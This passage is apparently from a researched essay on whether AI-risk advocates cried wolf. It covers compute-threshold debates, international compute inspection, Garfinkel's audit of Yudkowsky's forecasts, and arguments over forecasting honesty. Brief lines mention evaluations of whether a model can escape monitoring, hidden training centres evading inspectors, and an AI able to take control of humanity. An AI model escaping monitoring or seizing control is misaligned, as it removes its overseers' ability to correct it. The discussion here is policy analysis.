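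It is less clear that the 10^26 threshold would have missed the most dangerous models. Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Claude Mythos and Claude Fable having exceeded it. If they did, the threshold would have caught the model whose hacking ability caused alarm in April, while missing other advanced models that were perhaps less dangerous. Outsiders can't settle this without a compute figure for each model.

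Even informed observers had trouble guessing how much compute was used to train a model. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, as saying Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, though future models would be "much bigger". That may have been true of Mythos, but most of Anthropic's leading models in 2026 did not pass 10^26 FLOP, contrary to what some readers might have inferred.

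The 10^23 threshold was too low because its supporters overestimated what models of that size could do, while the 10^26 threshold now looks too high because training became more efficient. Advocates who always exaggerated the danger would have erred only by setting thresholds too low, so the second mistake suggests that they did not always exaggerate. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because governments chose the higher number after listening to companies as well as campaigners, and mostly wanted to avoid burdening small developers.

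That burden is Sacks's main objection to a newer proposal. In October 2026, after leaving his White House post, he criticised a safety bill that treated models above 10^25 operations as the frontier and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that large companies could afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

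Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure weakened that comparison. If training some record-setting models takes fewer than 10^26 operations, a limit of 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below what they use. But Sacks may still be right about the small companies. As training becomes cheaper, more of them will be able to afford 10^25 operations, and a fixed limit will cover both a leading laboratory and a start-up whose model is years behind.

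The disclosure matters more for plans to control AI internationally. Many of them rely on inspectors watching large groups of chips, and assume that nobody can train a dangerous model without such a group. backslashN cites a proposal called Plan A, which would let researchers share improved training methods openly because inspectors would be watching every computer centre large enough to exploit them. If those methods let a small, hidden centre train a dangerous model, sharing them would add to the danger. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as Plan A's supporters had assumed. Supporters of compute limits now have to explain which of their assumptions still hold, as supporters of the 10^23 limit had to.

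In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and assist users. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, Radar Digital reports. Later training made the difference, and a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more of it. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model's abilities, of whether it can escape monitoring, and of how much AI contributes to building its successors. These tests measure the danger more directly but are harder to write into law than a number of operations.

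### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

The most thorough attempt to audit an advocate's record came from within the movement. Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other thoughtful people who had long studied AI risk. Yudkowsky had recently written as if human extinction were virtually certain, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were accepting this because Yudkowsky had said it.

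Two of the forecasts Garfinkel found had clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought people were virtually certain to misuse it with devastating results. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and his institute began designing a programming language for the purpose. A critic would want to know about these forecasts, though they would not have met the standard of the later Twitter search, because the first concerned a different technology and the second predicted a success.

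A third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement making a few discoveries and, without much computing power, writing an AI that could improve its own code. He suggested that the world's output might then plausibly grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week. At 3% a year, the same growth would take more than 1,500 years. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had given weak reasons for such an extreme claim, and that later progress, which has depended on huge amounts of data and computing power, fitted Hanson's side better. Sacks later attributed the premise of a sudden leap to "doomers" in general, though by 2022 many safety researchers had become less convinced of it.

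Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a complete review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also estimated a roughly 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. The reflections he added after the discussion are a good example of genuine updating. He conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserved, that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he might drop one about a theoretical argument. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

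Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the method penalizes anyone who says something new, because people who make no bold claims have no embarrassing ones on record. For a pioneer, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was often overconfident, but would correct for that and then take his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. Being early may even be a sign of overconfidence, since people who require less evidence can reach conclusions sooner.

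Ngo argued that the exact probabilities seldom matter much. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a project and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence and gives it 30% of the weight would get 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 20.5%. That is only about twice the 10% the funder would use if they ignored him, and estimates of a research project's value are usually uncertain by far more than a factor of two.

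Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that the numbers matter a lot when people choose between causes. Shah had heard secondhand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. On that view, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone is useful only in the one future out of 10,000 that AI does not destroy. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 50%, it is useful in half of all futures, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable. Shah's example is more useful to people deciding whether to work on AI or pandemics, while Ngo's is more useful to people who have already chosen AI and want to know which ideas to pursue. The public's situation is closer to the one Shah describes, because a warning about extinction competes for attention and money with warnings about other dangers.

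### The claim that the advocates were right

Some former sceptics think the record favours the advocates. One American journalist attended a conference of effective altruists in 2015 and worried in an article that speculation about AI was distracting them from helping the poor. In 2026 he wrote that he had been plainly wrong. The people he had met there included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. He now trusts their community much more, partly because two forecasters associated with it, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, had made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025. Their main error was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did.

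Like a list of false alarms, this argument relies on cases chosen after the outcomes were known. He named the people whose bets had succeeded, but others at the conference may have devoted years to ideas that failed. He also singled out Cotra and Wildeford after learning how well they had done. If 100 people each make a bold forecast with a 10% chance of success, about ten will look prescient, and a journalist will remember having met them. The 2022 forecasting tournament is better evidence because its organisers recorded everyone's answers beforehand. Its experts were less surprised by AI's progress than the superforecasters were, but they were no more accurate across all the questions.

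He credited the advocates only with being right that AI might become enormously important, which is one premise of their warning. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave a 20% chance that very powerful AI would arrive by 2040, and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for an overall risk of 2%. If the arrival of such AI now seems 90% likely, the risk rises to 9%. For someone who put the chance of catastrophe given such AI at 0.1%, the overall risk would rise from 0.02% to 0.09%. Both should be four and a half times as worried as before, but they still disagree by a factor of 100, because progress in AI has not tested whether very powerful AI would cause a catastrophe.

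One reader of his essay granted that the advocates had been right about the technology but doubted that they had made it safer, because companies have their own reasons to want reliable products and films had been warning of hostile machines since 1968. Others replied that advocates had built up institutes for testing models and had trained many of the people who work there. That dispute is about what the warnings achieved, which is a separate question from whether they were true.

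### Advice to make fewer predictions

The essay in defence of the advocates ended with suggestions for avoiding the charge in future. The writer advised anyone who gives a date to emphasise how uncertain it is, and anyone who proposes a strict rule to explain that it guards against a catastrophe that is possible but not certain. The writer also suggested, less confidently, that advocates spend less effort forecasting when powerful AI will arrive and more planning for an early arrival. "The less numerous and specific our forecasts", the writer reasoned, the harder it will be to accuse advocates of crying wolf.

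A plan for powerful AI in 2027 would probably differ little from a plan for 2028, but a precise year attracts most of the attention, as it did for *AI 2027*. Jack Clark, however, concluded from his experience with GPT-2 that people who can't say when a danger will arrive should hesitate to demand policies against it now. Preparing without a precise date is compatible with Clark's view if the policy imposes little burden and is useful in any case, such as testing new models. The two conflict when the policy is a ban, because the burden of a ban depends heavily on how many years it lasts before the danger would have appeared.

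The objection to vaguer forecasts is that they would protect advocates' credibility by making mistakes harder to find, not necessarily by making the forecasts more accurate. In recent years Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give dates for AI, which the essay's writer admits is either to his credit or "a ginormous cop-out". Without dates, nobody can check his current views the way Garfinkel checked his old ones.

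Stressing uncertainty is very different from making fewer forecasts. Someone who is unsure can give a danger a 10% chance of occurring by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. If it has not occurred by 2030, the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, which is excellent. When an event fails to occur, forecasters lose little by having been honest about their uncertainty. Others can also check their record, which is impossible if they refuse to give any figure.

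Other advocates reject hedging altogether. One commenter, who put the chance of doom at around 90%, argued that cautious language never produces urgent political action, and that many people will accept a 10% risk of extinction but very few will accept 90%. The commenter was willing to be accused of crying wolf if humanity survived, since events with a 10% chance are not rare. This position is consistent for someone who believes the risk is 90%, but someone who believes it is 10% and sounds more certain in order to be heard would be misleading people and would deserve the accusation. The commenter also thought that overconfidence damages credibility only among technical experts, but Sacks's remarks suggest that it damages credibility with government officials too.

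Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, taking the risk that the essay advised against. Under the demanding definition that Redwood Research quotes, such an AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch, and able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. Observers can check those abilities one at a time, so a partial failure would be informative.

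The essay's writer did not entirely follow the advice either. The writer said that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years at most, it will be fair to conclude that the AI safety community cried wolf. That sets a deadline of early 2035, but the two sides would still have to agree beforehand on how to test for this capability, because an AI that could take control but never tried to would look much like one that could not.
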